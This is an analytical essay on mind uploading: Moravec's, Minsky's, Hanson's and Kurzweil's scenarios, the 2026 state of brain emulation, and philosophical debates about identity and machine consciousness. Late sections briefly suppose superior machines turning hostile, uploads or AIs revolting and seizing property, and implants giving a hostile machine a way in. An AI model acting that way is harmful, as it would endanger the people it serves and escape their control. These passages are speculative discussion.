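One of Minsky's self-copying factories, doubling every week, would become a million in twenty weeks, so a million machines is less extravagant than it sounds. His figure of a trillion parts is more questionable, because later in the same article he gives the brain about 100 trillion synapses. If each synapse counted as a part, assembly would take nearly 28 hours. That is still quick, but it leaves out the harder problem of finding out what each part should be, which Minsky set aside.

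Minsky also estimated that a person could learn about three billion bits in a century, or about one bit for every 30,000 of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. He took this as a sign that the brain has plenty of spare room. It also suggests that what a person has learned might be a fairly small amount to preserve, although he acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for skills such as painting or skiing. But unless the builders knew which synapses held those bits, they would have to examine all of them to make a copy.

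### What the routes assume

| Route | What it copies | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's surgery | The signals of each clump or layer | Instruments can read every neuron in living tissue, and a brief test can confirm the match |
| Single scan | The structure of the whole brain at one moment | Structure is enough to work out behaviour |
| Worn computer | What the owner says and does | Outward behaviour reveals the whole mind |
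| Computer in the corpus callosum | Traffic between the brain's halves | This traffic reveals what happens in the parts that don't use it |
| Minsky's replacement | Each part's effects on other parts | Researchers can learn what every part does, and machines can build substitutes for it |

All the routes depend on copying what each part of the brain does without copying its fine detail. Minsky argued for this, writing that the builders "would not need to know every minute detail". He reasoned that a brain could not work if it depended on every detail, because each system in a living thing has evolved to ignore most of what goes on in the smaller systems beneath it. Reproducing the effects that each part has on the others should therefore be enough to copy a brain.

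This is a good argument that most details do not matter, but it does not identify the ones that do. Brains survive the loss of many cells, yet a small dose of a drug that acts on one kind of receptor can change a person's mood. Moravec's surgeon avoids the question by adjusting each program until its signals match the original's, whatever its inner workings. Moravec's revised estimate of the brain's computing power also relied on replacing neurons with efficient programs. Both men relied on the assumption that some detail could safely be left out, and only experiments could show how much.

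Moravec also assumed that people could edit their own minds after the transfer. At a thousand times normal speed, a month would feel like most of a century, so he expected people to change their programs to postpone boredom and enlarge their memories. A program can reproduce a brain's signals without anyone understanding how they add up to a mind, but safely editing boredom would require that understanding.

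### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now call the general goal whole-brain emulation, but they have no instrument like the hand of Moravec's surgeon. Scanners that work from outside the skull cannot pick out single neurons, and implanted electrodes reach only a few thousand at a time. A complete wiring map therefore requires a dead brain. Researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the nerve fibres from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Of Moravec's routes, the single scan is the most similar to this method, though his patient was supposed to survive the scan.

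The largest map of a whole brain is of a male fruit fly's. Google Research announced it with the Janelia research campus in Virginia on 3 September 2026, in *A connectomics milestone*. The map contains 166,700 neurons, according to a press release from the Medical Research Council's molecular biology laboratory in Cambridge (*World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, WebWire), and about 125 million connections, according to an Italian news report (*La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*, ilsoftware.it). A human brain has roughly half a million times as many neurons.

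Researchers have mapped only small samples of mammal brains. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest from a mouse is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample is about the same size, less than a millionth of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Mapping costs have fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. Even at that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and large mammal neurons are harder to trace.

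*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, points out that a wiring map shows which cells touch and how often, but not how strong each signal is or how learning changes it. To turn the wiring map of a female fly into a working model, a group at Berkeley in 2024 treated every neuron as a simple device that collects current, fires at a threshold and resets. The group set the strength of each connection by counting synapses and gave all the neurons the same threshold and timing, since nobody could measure these cell by cell. Activity in the model's sugar-sensing neurons spread to the cell that extends the fly's mouthparts, as it does in a living fly. When the group used light to switch on the predicted cells in living flies, some predictions held and others failed.

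In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems made a stronger claim, announcing that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. The newspaper distinguishes between what comes from the fly's measured wiring and what engineers added. The same caution applies to the male fly's map, which programmers soon had playing the video game *DOOM*. According to ilsoftware.it, the programmers chose which cells would move the player and fire the gun.

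At the other extreme, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated a network the size of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The machine sustained about 24 quadrillion arithmetic operations a second, about 240 times Moravec's final estimate for a brain. The neurons are the same simple kind as those in the fly model. The number of neurons in each small region and the likelihood of connections between regions come from brain scans, but the individual connections are random.

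That randomness also let the simulation fit in memory. The program regenerates each synapse from a random-number formula whenever it needs it, instead of storing them all. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about a fifth. This method could not compress a particular person's synapses, because their details would have to be kept. The synapses are also fixed, since Feng and colleagues judged that the evidence on how synapses change was too weak to model across a whole brain. An upload with fixed synapses could not learn the way a living brain does.

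More realistic neurons make simulations much slower. A review, *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), reports that a detailed model of one area of rat cortex needs about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes of activity, more than 800 times slower than real time.

Zanichelli and colleagues think the bigger obstacle is a lack of data. No one has recorded every pulse from even 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain, and they doubt that anyone will soon do so in a mammal. Moravec's surgeon would partly avoid this problem, since the hand has to record only one layer at a time. But they also report that recordings alone are often not enough to determine how a model should behave, because different settings can fit the same recordings. Researchers need to stimulate cells and see what changes, but Moravec's surgeon only observes the tissue and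 uses the electrodes to insert the program's output.

Zanichelli and colleagues also consider Minsky's question about how much detail a copy needs unresolved. Researchers still don't know whether a faithful copy must include particular proteins, the brain's non-neuronal cells, or the chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend settling this first in worms, flies and young fish. Researchers published the first map of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986, and models of the worm now reproduce some basic behaviours.

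In November 2026 a group at Stanford announced a more ambitious plan. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes it as a model of the human brain trained on data that scientists will collect over five years. Training a model on recordings is closer to Moravec's wearable computer than to his surgery. The article notes that questions remain about whether the plan is feasible or useful.

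## Would the mind in the machine be the same person?

Even if the surgery works perfectly and the program in the new body has all the patient's memories and habits, the patient might still be dead. If the program is a new person who wrongly believes that it used to have a brain, uploading has not saved the patient. Moravec seems to have grown more aware of this problem. In 1978 he wanted a process that would give people the machines' advantages "at small personal cost". In *After Life*, he changed the condition to "without loss of personal identity".

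### Pattern identity and the matter transmitter

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec imagined a critic who accepts that the operation would work but calls the copy "a self-deluded imposter" whose adventures are no comfort to the corpse. He called the assumption behind this complaint body identity, the view that a person is the stuff of a particular human body and survives only while that stuff continues without a break. Moravec preferred pattern identity, which defines a person as "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body". On this view, the person survives if the process continues, and Moravec dismissed the rest as "mere jelly".

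Moravec compared the two views using a matter transmitter, a science-fiction fax machine for solid objects. The transmitter scans an object, identifying its atoms one at a time and knocking each of them out. It sends a list of the atoms to a receiver, which builds a duplicate from a local supply. Moravec raised two awkward cases. If nobody has switched the receiver on, the traveller dies. Switching it on doesn't change what happens in the transmitter, so perhaps the traveller always dies. And if two receivers pick up the same message, two people walk out with equal claims to be the traveller.

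A believer in body identity will say that the transmitter kills the traveller. Moravec thought that the traveller's pattern passes from the old body into the beam and then into a new body, without being destroyed on the way. He also accepted that if two receivers each produce a person, both are the traveller. He argued that people find this absurd only because, in their experience so far, each person has had one body.

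Moravec compared a person to the message "I am not jelly", which went from his brain through a keyboard and a computer into many printed books. He argued that there is still only one message, and that it lasts until the last copy fades and nobody remembers it. Someone who believes in body identity can agree that a sentence survives when one book burns and still think that a person is like the book, so the comparison gives them no reason to change their mind.

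### Killing one copy at once, or after a year

Unlike printed sentences, people keep changing. Moravec therefore added that two copies of a person begin to diverge as soon as both are running, and after a while are different people. If someone kills one copy the instant it arrives, the traveller lives on in the other, and everything she might have done or thought is still possible. If someone kills one copy after both have lived for a year, the killer is "the murderer of a unique human being". Moravec did not say how long it takes for one person to become two. He considered this about as hard as deciding when a fetus becomes a person.

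Moravec's surgery fits this rule well. Each layer of living tissue runs alongside its simulation only for a short test before the surgeon cuts it away, so the two have little time to diverge. The single scan fits it badly, because the original patient gets up afterwards, as mortal as before. Moravec joked that the clinic should dispose of the old body properly, but by his own rule, doing so a year later would be murder. If the clinic lets the original live, he gains nothing. He will still grow old and face whatever the machines do to people, while the copy, by then a different person, is safe.

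The rule is also hard to reconcile with Moravec's advice about backups. He suggested that people keep a recent copy of their minds on tape, so that in a fatal accident they would lose only their experiences since the copy, and "most of you would be saved". If the tape is a year old, the accident destroys a year of one person's experience and leaves someone who has everything from before that year. Killing one of two copies a year after the copying destroys exactly as much, yet Moravec called that murder. He could answer that a year-old tape is not recent, and that its owner really has died. But then a woman who loses a year's memories to a head injury has died too, and the survivor is a different person.

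Hardly anyone would say that about the head injury. Killing the copy seems worse because it ends the life of someone who wants to go on living, which a measure of lost information leaves out. Moravec expected people with good backups to go on fearing death, but he dismissed this fear as a leftover from evolution, no better a guide to reality than fear of flying is to accident rates. A nervous passenger is mistaken because the plane will probably land with him on board, but the two sides disagree about whether a person survives through a backup.

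### Parfit and Chalmers

The philosopher Derek Parfit had worked through similar puzzles in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two years before Moravec's Yale talk. He did not discuss uploading, but the philosopher David Chalmers later extended his reasoning to it. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014), an excerpt from a 2010 paper, describes Parfit's case of a person whose brain halves end up in separate bodies, where both go on working. The two survivors are different people, so they cannot both be identical to the original. Parfit concluded that the original has a special relation to each of them, which he called R. It consists of psychological links such as memory, intention and character, and Parfit held that it matters more than identity.

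Parfit's position is tidier than Moravec's. If both people who leave the receivers are the traveller, they are also the same person as each other, and it is hard to see how one person could become two and still be both. Parfit could say that each of them has what matters in the traveller's survival, without saying that the traveller is identical to either. Psychological links can also be stronger or weaker, which fits Moravec's idea that an older backup saves less of its owner. But this means a patient who asks whether she will survive could be told "mostly", which may not reassure her.

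Chalmers gave one argument against surviving an upload and one in favour. In the argument against, a machine scans a man called Dave without harming him and creates a digital version. The biological Dave keeps his house and his friends, and it is natural to say that he is Dave and the digital one is a copy. If the digital version is not Dave while the brain is alive, it would be odd for it to become Dave when someone destroys the brain. Some philosophers accept this oddity and hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to him, so the upload is Dave only if the biological Dave is gone. On that theory, disposing of the old body would turn Moravec's copy into the patient.

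In the argument for survival, surgeons replace one percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job, and finish after a hundred months. If Dave is the same person after each step, he is the same person after all of them:

Dave = Dave after month 1 = Dave after month 2 = … = Dave after month 100.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find the step that killed Dave. The surgeons could make each step as small as a single neuron, and people lose neurons all the time without dying. The surgeons could also work faster, taking hours and then seconds, until it is hard to see why replacing the whole brain at once should be any different. A critic can answer that survival comes in degrees and Dave gradually ceases to exist over the hundred months, or that he survives only because of the intermediate stages, which an instant copy lacks.

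The two arguments reach opposite conclusions about uploading that destroys the brain all at once, so at least one of them must be wrong. Chalmers leaned towards survival but said he would hesitate before undergoing it. He was reasonably confident about gradual uploading, especially if the patient stays conscious throughout, as Moravec had described. But the argument from gradual to instant uploading can also be reversed. Someone who is sure that instant uploading kills the patient, and who sees no real difference between the two, ought to refuse gradual uploading too.

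Philosophers disagree. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive teletransportation and 31 percent thought that they die. Among those who believed that survival depends on psychological continuity, 67 percent thought people survive and 22 percent thought they die. Among those who believed it depends on a living brain or organism, 12 percent thought people survive and 70 percent thought they die. The survey did not ask about uploading, which raises a further worry because it replaces the living brain with a computer.

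### Would the program be conscious?

If computer programs have no experiences, then it hardly matters whose memories an upload contains. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a set of rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules the man passes back answers so good that they take him for a Chinese speaker. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he does not understand Chinese.

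Searle thought his argument applied to any computer simulation of human mental phenomena, which would include Moravec's. He also considered a program that copies a Chinese speaker's brain synapse by synapse. He replaced the rules with a system of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse and the man opens and shuts the valves. Searle thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

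Moravec answered Searle in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil* (1999). He agreed that the understanding is not in the usual places in the man's brain, but located it in the changing pattern of symbols on all the paper that the man shuffles. Searle, he wrote, could not accept that "real meaning can exist in mere patterns", although programmers rely on this every day. The same computer memory can hold a number one day and a snippet of sound the next, and in a robot's program it might hold a belief or a feeling. In *Existence as Ascription*, he applied this to a conscious program living in a simulated world inside a single computer. He held that an interpretation connects the outside view, of a device stepping through states, with the inside view, of a mind experiencing its own existence.

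Searle could reply that somebody has to do the interpreting. Moravec's answer also makes it hard to say what would not count as a mind, and he had already explored this idea at Yale. He recalled how the mathematician Gauss, as a schoolboy, added the numbers from 1 to 100 by noticing that they form fifty pairs that each add up to 101. A computer could reorganise a simulated person just as radically, until no step matched any step in the original, and Moravec thought the person would survive. He then asked whether a description of a person in a book might be enough, if a superintelligent reader worked out what the person would do next. He suggested that the person's future experiences might already be implicit in the description, even without a reader. He was "not prepared to take it any further". Doing so would have made it hard to explain the purpose of the surgery, since a pattern that exists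 whether or not anyone runs it would not need to be moved into a machine to survive.

Penrose criticized the surgery when he reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He found the scene horrific and doubted that the patient's push-button was a reliable test. He argued that the cerebral cortex works so subtly that the patient might well not notice when a small part of it stopped working. As the surgeon removed more, less of the patient would remain to notice anything, and "his awareness would thus pass away", whatever the computer could do afterwards.

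Chalmers has the best answer to this. He supposes that each new part sends exactly the same signals as the part it replaces, so the patient behaves as before and still says that nothing has changed. If awareness vanished all at once, it would have to depend on a single neuron, which is hard to believe. If it faded, patients might, for example, see in black and white while sincerely describing colours. They would be badly wrong about their own minds without being confused in any other way. Chalmers finds this implausible too and concludes that consciousness would probably last throughout, though he admits that the alternative remains logically possible. Some people who go blind after brain damage deny it, but their behaviour shows that they can't see. Chalmers's patients would behave normally, so no test of behaviour could show that he was wrong.

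Penrose also complained that Moravec had not told his readers that his basic assumption was controversial. Moravec assumed that the brain is a kind of computer and that the right computation produces awareness in any material. Searle allowed that a computer might reproduce everything a brain does, but denied that it would thereby be conscious. Penrose believed that conscious thought involves physical processes that no computer of the present kind can even imitate. Moravec's patient would be in the most danger if Searle is right, because the simulation would pass every test without being conscious. If Penrose is right, the simulation should sooner or later fail to match the tissue, and the surgeon could stop.

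In *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, Moravec (1995) replied to a later book in which Penrose had used a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. For any fixed system that certifies mathematical proofs, one can construct a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot certify this sentence". If the system never makes mistakes, the sentence is true and the system cannot certify it. Penrose held that people can see that it is true and therefore understand something that the machine cannot.

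Moravec wrote a dialogue in which a robot offers Penrose the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." Penrose cannot believe it without making a mistake, yet the robot can see that it is true. A blind spot of this kind therefore does not show a lack of understanding. This is a good reply to the argument from Gödel, but it does not address the fear that awareness might fade away during the operation. The robot boasts of a model, made from scans of Penrose's brain, that predicts what he will say, but nobody in the dialogue asks whether the model feels anything.

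Minsky had less patience with such doubts. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, a revised profile based on a day they spent together in May 1993, Horgan (2026) reports that Minsky called consciousness a "trivial" issue that he had already solved. Minsky regarded it as a "low-grade system for keeping records", and thought that programs able to retrace their own steps were far more conscious than people. By that standard an uploaded mind would be no less conscious than the original and might be much more so. But Searle and Penrose were asking about pain, hope and awareness, and a system might keep a perfect record of having been in pain without feeling any. A former associate had warned Horgan not to use Minsky's outrageous remarks unless Minsky repeated them three times, so he may have meant his claims about consciousness less firmly than they sound.

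### Information without a body

In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles objected to the idea of separating a mind from its body. She traced the idea to Alan Turing's proposal that a machine counts as thinking if its typed answers pass for a person's, a test that leaves out the body. Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener had contributed by defining information as distinct from whatever carries it. From there it was a small step, she argued, to imagine information as "a kind of bodiless fluid" that could pass from one material to another unchanged. Moravec took that step when he described human identity as a pattern. Hayles replied that the particular character of thought depends on the body that does the thinking.

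Moravec's definition of a person covers what goes on in the "head and body", and his patient wakes with new eyes and limbs. But the surgeon copies only the brain, and the patient chooses the new body's style, colour and material. If moods and desires depend on hormones, hunger and a heartbeat, a person who wakes without them might soon have a different character. An engineer could answer by simulating the glands and the gut as well, but that would enlarge the pattern to be copied and make the operation harder. Hayles would still say that this treats living as a kind of information processing. An experiment could not easily settle the disagreement, because a copy that behaved just like the original would convince only people who already believed that a person is a pattern.

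About a decade later, in *H-: Wrestling with Transhumanism*, an essay for Metanexus, Hayles admitted that she had "naively thought" her criticism would put an end to such ideas, which had instead gained far more followers. She mentioned Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which uploaded people cannot bear the knowledge that they have become programs, and try to kill themselves within fifteen minutes. The novel is not evidence about real uploads, but even a perfect copy would have to cope with finding out what it was, which Moravec's cheerful patient never has to do.

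### The self that dissolves

Even if all these objections fail and the patient survives the operation, conscious and content, Moravec expected the patient's individuality to wear away through the trade in memories that he had been predicting since the 1970s. In *After Life*, he argued that the temptation to trade would be "overwhelming", because no mind could hold all of civilisation's knowledge and other people would often have better skills on offer. In the long run, people would mostly remember things that had happened to others.

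By Moravec's own definition, a person whose mind has filled with strangers' memories has not survived. He defined a person as a pattern, so replacing most of the pattern replaces the person. He held that one year of separate experience makes two copies into different people, and taking in so many strangers' memories changes a mind far more than that. Moravec admitted at Yale that personal death "is not banished", but he thought it would lose its sting, because someone who had sunk into the shared pool of memories could be reassembled for a while afterwards. A person could refuse to trade memories, but he warned that competition would force even immortals to change in ways they had not chosen. He concluded that in the very long run it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on alone or with transcribed humans among them.

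Minsky encountered the same difficulty in a different way. He told Horgan that with a backup copy of his mind he could risk dangerous pursuits such as taking LSD or converting to a religion. He thought religious experience could quickly destroy a person's brain. If it destroyed his, that Minsky would still be lost by Moravec's rule, and the backup would be a man who had never converted. Minsky also wanted to know how Yo-Yo Ma feels when he plays the cello, but he doubted that he ever could. In Horgan's paraphrase, he would need all of Ma's memories, so he would have to become Ma and stop being Minsky.

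Horgan took this to mean that minds are ultimately irreducible and unknowable, but that does not necessarily follow. Even if scientists could understand and copy Ma's mind completely, it might still be impossible for anyone else to have his experience and remain themselves. If so, that would limit the trade in memories that Moravec looked forward to, because someone who took only a few of Ma's memories would have their own reaction to them, while someone who took enough to feel what Ma feels would be replaced by him.

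Vinge thought that even a mind that kept to itself would face this problem. A mind that never grew could not live forever, because within a few thousand years it would become something like "a repeating tape loop". A mind that did grow would eventually look back at its original self, and Vinge asked what fellow-feeling it could have with that self. The later being would contain everything the original was, he wrote, "but vastly more". He took some comfort in the thought that much of what people value, such as knowledge, memory and thought, need never be lost, but he did not list the individual among his examples. He also wondered whether people might one day tell themselves apart from others by the speed of the connection between them, so that two minds with a fast enough link would count as one.

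Moravec's speed control would make these changes happen quickly. A mind running a thousand times faster than a brain lives a year in under nine hours, so two copies made in the morning would be different people by evening, if a year is enough to separate them. Vinge's few thousand years would pass in a few calendar years. Gradual uploading could therefore carry a recognisable person past the death of the body, if pattern identity is right and programs can be conscious, but that person would not last long at full speed. A patient who wanted to remain herself would have to leave the control on "slow" and refuse to trade memories. She would then have ordinary human ability among much faster minds, the position Moravec wanted to help her escape.

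## Could people be transferred before machines took over?

Even a perfect operation would protect people from superior machines only if it arrived in time, that is, only if

year when ordinary people can upload ≤ year when machines surpass people + years for which the machines stay harmless.

Superior machines might stay harmless for a long time because their owners control them or because the machines still need people to run the factories. In that case, the control or the need would keep people safe, and uploading would help only if it were ready by the time that protection ended.

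Moravec expected capable machines to come first, but Robin Hanson, an AI researcher who later became an economist, thought uploads might arrive before them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines as the machines advanced.

### Moravec's surgeon is a robot

In *After Life*, Moravec's robot surgeon has "a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture", which it needs to write a program for each layer of tissue during the operation. A machine that could do this could presumably write other programs too, including better versions of its own. The operation also needs a computer that can run a human mind, so both that computer and machines that understand brains better than people do must exist before anyone can be transferred.

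Moravec had a reason for expecting capable robots before the transfer of people into machines. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) compares three ways of giving computers the abilities of a mind. Moravec called imitating nervous systems "very slow", partly because examining working brains is tedious, though he allowed that new instruments might change this. He estimated that programs that imitate conscious reasoning had solved perhaps a millionth of the problem. He expected the fastest progress from robotics, which borrows a few hints from biology and ignores the rest. Uploading needs the first method in its hardest form, because the surgeon has to reproduce one particular brain well enough to satisfy its owner. Moravec accordingly dated robots with human-scale computers to 2030–2040. He discussed replacing a person's whole body and brain only when describing the world around 2050,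 in which robots already do most of the work.

This order also raises a question of trust, since the patient lets a robot put its hand inside her skull and remove her brain. She would be foolish to have the operation if robots that capable were hostile, and she would not need it to escape from them if they were trustworthy. The operation could let her join the machines, as Moravec wanted, but they would have to be safe before it began.

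A defender could answer that some robots might be trustworthy, and that a friendly surgeon could equip people to face the others. But Moravec's forecast for people who converted late is grim. He used "Ex" for a former human converted into a robot or a program, and also for a robot company that had lost its parent firm. He expected Exes to compete in space, where one that fell behind its neighbours was "likely to be eaten", its matter, energy and useful thoughts put to another's purposes. This might be the routine fate of "humans who dally too long on slow Earth". A few might escape. Others might agree terms with an established Ex before it absorbed them, and Moravec compared them to graduates meeting recruiters, or to Faust inviting bids for his soul.

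### Hanson's case for uploads first

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, argued that people could be copied into machines before anyone designed a machine as intelligent as a person. The paper appeared in *Extropy*, a magazine for enthusiasts of future technology, and Moravec and Vinge both commented on drafts. After nine years in AI research, Hanson suspected that designing intelligence from scratch might be among the hardest design problems people ever faced. Computers would keep improving, so they might become as powerful as a brain before anyone knew how to write intelligent software for them, and a copied brain could supply that software.

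Hanson compared copying a brain to porting, which means moving a program to a different kind of computer. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it works if she understands the language it is written in. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of its small parts, which might be synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Each part has a limited number of internal states and a limited number of ways to affect its neighbours. Researchers would work out how each kind of part changes in response to the others, take a brain apart, record the state and connections of every part, and run the resulting model. Hanson thought that a "good enough" model of the parts must exist, because the relevant physics is local and finite and brains stay stable under small disturbances, but he admitted that it might be hard to find.

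Moravec's surgeon knows how brains work in general, while Hanson's technicians would need to understand only the parts. This allowed Hanson to expect uploads before AI. He also expected many early copies to get details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, and to go mad or attempt suicide. If no one understood the larger organisation of the brain, it would be hard to tell which part had caused the trouble.

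In a later talk, Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, supported his view of AI with an informal survey. He had asked researchers with at least twenty years in the field how far it had moved towards human-level ability in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way, with no sign of speeding up:

20 years ÷ 10% = 200 years, and 20 years ÷ 5% = 400 years.

The estimate assumes that progress stays steady and that experts can measure the distance to a goal that no one has reached.

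### What cheap copying would do to wages

In his 1994 paper, Hanson argued that uploads would be worth money. Without human-level AI, tools make people more productive but can't replace them, so employers would still pay for human minds. He expected investors to fund brain scans and some people to volunteer even if the scan destroyed their brains.

Copying then changes the supply of workers, because a copy of a skilled upload can start work at once, while a child takes years to raise and train. The number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could make computers and bodies for them, as long as someone paid for them.

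Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. A lender offers to pay for a copy of her. She will keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, while the copy will start with only the debt. She agrees if the copy could earn enough, after repaying the loan, for its life to be worth living. Each copy adds a lawyer to the market and lowers the wage a little, but she has reason to keep agreeing until a new copy could no longer earn that much.

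Suppose, for example, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, one upload finds life worth living on $50,000, and another will accept $30,000. The first stops making copies when the wage falls to $50,000, but the second continues until it falls to $30,000. By then, a large share of contract lawyers are copies of her, and most of the original lawyers have left the profession. A few willing uploads are enough to push wages down this far, so long as they can't agree among themselves to keep wages up.

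Other trades follow. If a job pays more than the lowest wage some upload would accept plus the cost of learning the job, lenders will finance copies of that upload to learn it. Hanson thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers, since early uploads would lack good bodies.

The process would also change what uploads want. Lenders would look for capable people willing to work for little. Each copy would have almost exactly the same values as its original, so those values would spread much faster than they do from parents to children. Hanson expected selection to favour uploads who earned the best long-term return on their copies. These uploads would give up comforts that did not make them more productive, and they would mind death less. They would think of a copy that ran out of money and lost its computer much as people think of a party they were too drunk to remember.

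Total wealth would rise, but most of the gain would go to people who owned something besides their own labour. A person with shares in the firms that lent to uploads would collect part of every copy's wages and could grow richer without working, while a person who had only a salary would lose most of it. Hanson held that, until uploads arrived, most wealth would consist of people's ability to work. Most people would therefore lose out unless they had swapped some of their future wages for shares, and he conceded that financial markets would have to develop ways to do this. If they did not, he wanted governments to tax uploads and compensate the losers. He noted that, measured per copy, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

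Hanson argued that the copies' poverty was not a misfortune, because the original had preferred many poor copies to one rich self, just as parents choose children over a life of leisure. This reasoning is more convincing for the original than for the copy, who remembers agreeing to the loan but does not have the house. A critic in The Anarchist Library added that because uploads would not die and leave their fortunes to the next generation, wealth would gradually pass from living people to machines.

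### Why Hanson wanted to hurry

Hanson urged people to speed up uploading research to make the transition fairer and smoother, not to defend against AI. He argued that if politicians delayed uploading, computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first uploads could run faster and copy themselves more cheaply. Their lead over everyone else would be larger, and in the extreme case billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. A delayed transition would probably also be more sudden, and he thought sudden changes made war and unrest more likely.

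In his paper he considered whether uploads might rebel, refusing to repay their loans and seizing everyone's property. He replied that short people could in principle kill all the tall people tonight, but they don't, partly because blond people might be the next victims and partly because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he wanted uploads to live, work and borrow among ordinary people, and he warned against treating them as property. In a footnote he applied the same argument to AIs capable of wanting to revolt. In another he advised people to prepare for AI as they would for uploads, by owning things other than their labour.

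Hanson's order of events could still support a safety argument. People who had lived as programs for years before anyone built an AI might be as fast as it was and able to copy themselves as easily. But most of these uploads would be copies of a few people who had accepted almost any conditions. Hanson told everyone else to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage". Uploads would also face a danger that people with biological bodies don't, because someone who stole a single copy could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. This is close to the outcome that Vinge feared more than extinction.

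### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil did not see people and machines as separate groups, one of which had to come first. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a review of his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he forecast that scanners would capture a whole human brain by 2020 to 2025. In the 2020s, he wrote, most people would have neural implants to improve their senses, memory and thinking.

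Kurzweil (1999), in *The Web Within Us*, predicted that implants would first connect the brain directly to the internet. By about 2030, billions of nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries, would scan it from the inside and communicate wirelessly with one another. Engineers would use the scans to learn how the brain works and copy its design into computers. The same nanobots could also work with living neurons to add memory and new connections. Kurzweil expected machine intelligence and human enhancement to advance together because nanobots would make both possible. He acknowledged that people without enhancements would not be able to keep up.

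His own dates, though, leave a gap of at least twenty years, and perhaps seventy, in which machines are ahead and many people have not yet merged with them. He expected the average personal computer to have the power of 1,000 human brains by 2029, but did not expect the clear distinction between human and machine intelligence to disappear until the second half of the century. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), he expected engineers to have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029 too. Machines would then "necessarily soar past" the human level, because they can pass what they learn directly to each other, whereas a person can't download their French into a friend. He promised the merger only "before this century is over".

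Merging might also preserve little of the person. Kurzweil described biological intelligence as barely growing and machine intelligence as growing ever faster, so in a brain enhanced a millionfold, the original would be about a millionth of the whole. In the 2008 article he asked how such a mind would differ from an AI modelled on a brain and left the question open.

He did see one danger in the nanobots. Governments, extremists or clever individuals could put trillions of them into food or water and use them to watch, influence or even control people's thoughts. He proposed patrol nanobots that would hunt down intruders as antivirus software does. That might work against human spies, but an implant would give a way in to a machine much cleverer than the designers of the patrols.

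| Author | Human-level machines | People become machines |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1994) | 2030–2040 | Around 2050, with the machines' help |
| Hanson (1994) | After uploads, no date | Before human-level AI, no date |
| Kurzweil (1999 and 2008) | About 2029 | Implants in the 2020s, full merger later in the century |

### The three orders in 2026

Moravec's order has held up best, although he was wrong to expect robotics to lead. In *After Life*, he wrote that artificial neural networks were best at simple learning tasks, like the conditioning of slugs, but the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks. Their developers trained them on vast amounts of text and images instead of copying them from brains, so slow brain research did not hold them back. No brain larger than a fruit fly's has been completely mapped.

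Hanson called his scenario "rather likely", but it depended on AI staying hard until brain copying worked, and that order now looks very unlikely. Programs now draft contracts like those of his imaginary lawyer. Hanson had half expected this, remarking in a footnote that the computers of 1994 might already be good enough for a slow AI contract lawyer. People still disagree about whether today's programs match human intelligence in general, but no one is close to uploading a mouse.

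Hanson's economic argument may hold even if his forecast is wrong. A program that can do a lawyer's whole job can be copied a thousand times within hours, at the cost of the computers. Unlike an upload, the program does not need a life worth living, so nothing stops the wage from falling to the cost of running it. It is also not a copy of any particular lawyer, so no lawyer can profit by being the one everybody copies. The gains go to whoever owns the programs and the computers, which makes Hanson's advice to own assets more urgent than it was in his scenario.

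Kurzweil was right that AI would advance quickly in the 2020s, but wrong that human minds would be enlarged alongside it. The brain scans he expected by 2025 are still far from available. Companies are testing brain implants, but mostly on people with paralysis or other serious conditions. He had linked the two advances because he expected engineers to get the software of intelligence by copying the brain. In 2008 he mentioned neural networks as another approach, but still thought the brain would be the model in the end. Developers turned out not to need that model, so AI advanced without the scanners that were supposed to enlarge human minds.

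### Can people still catch up?

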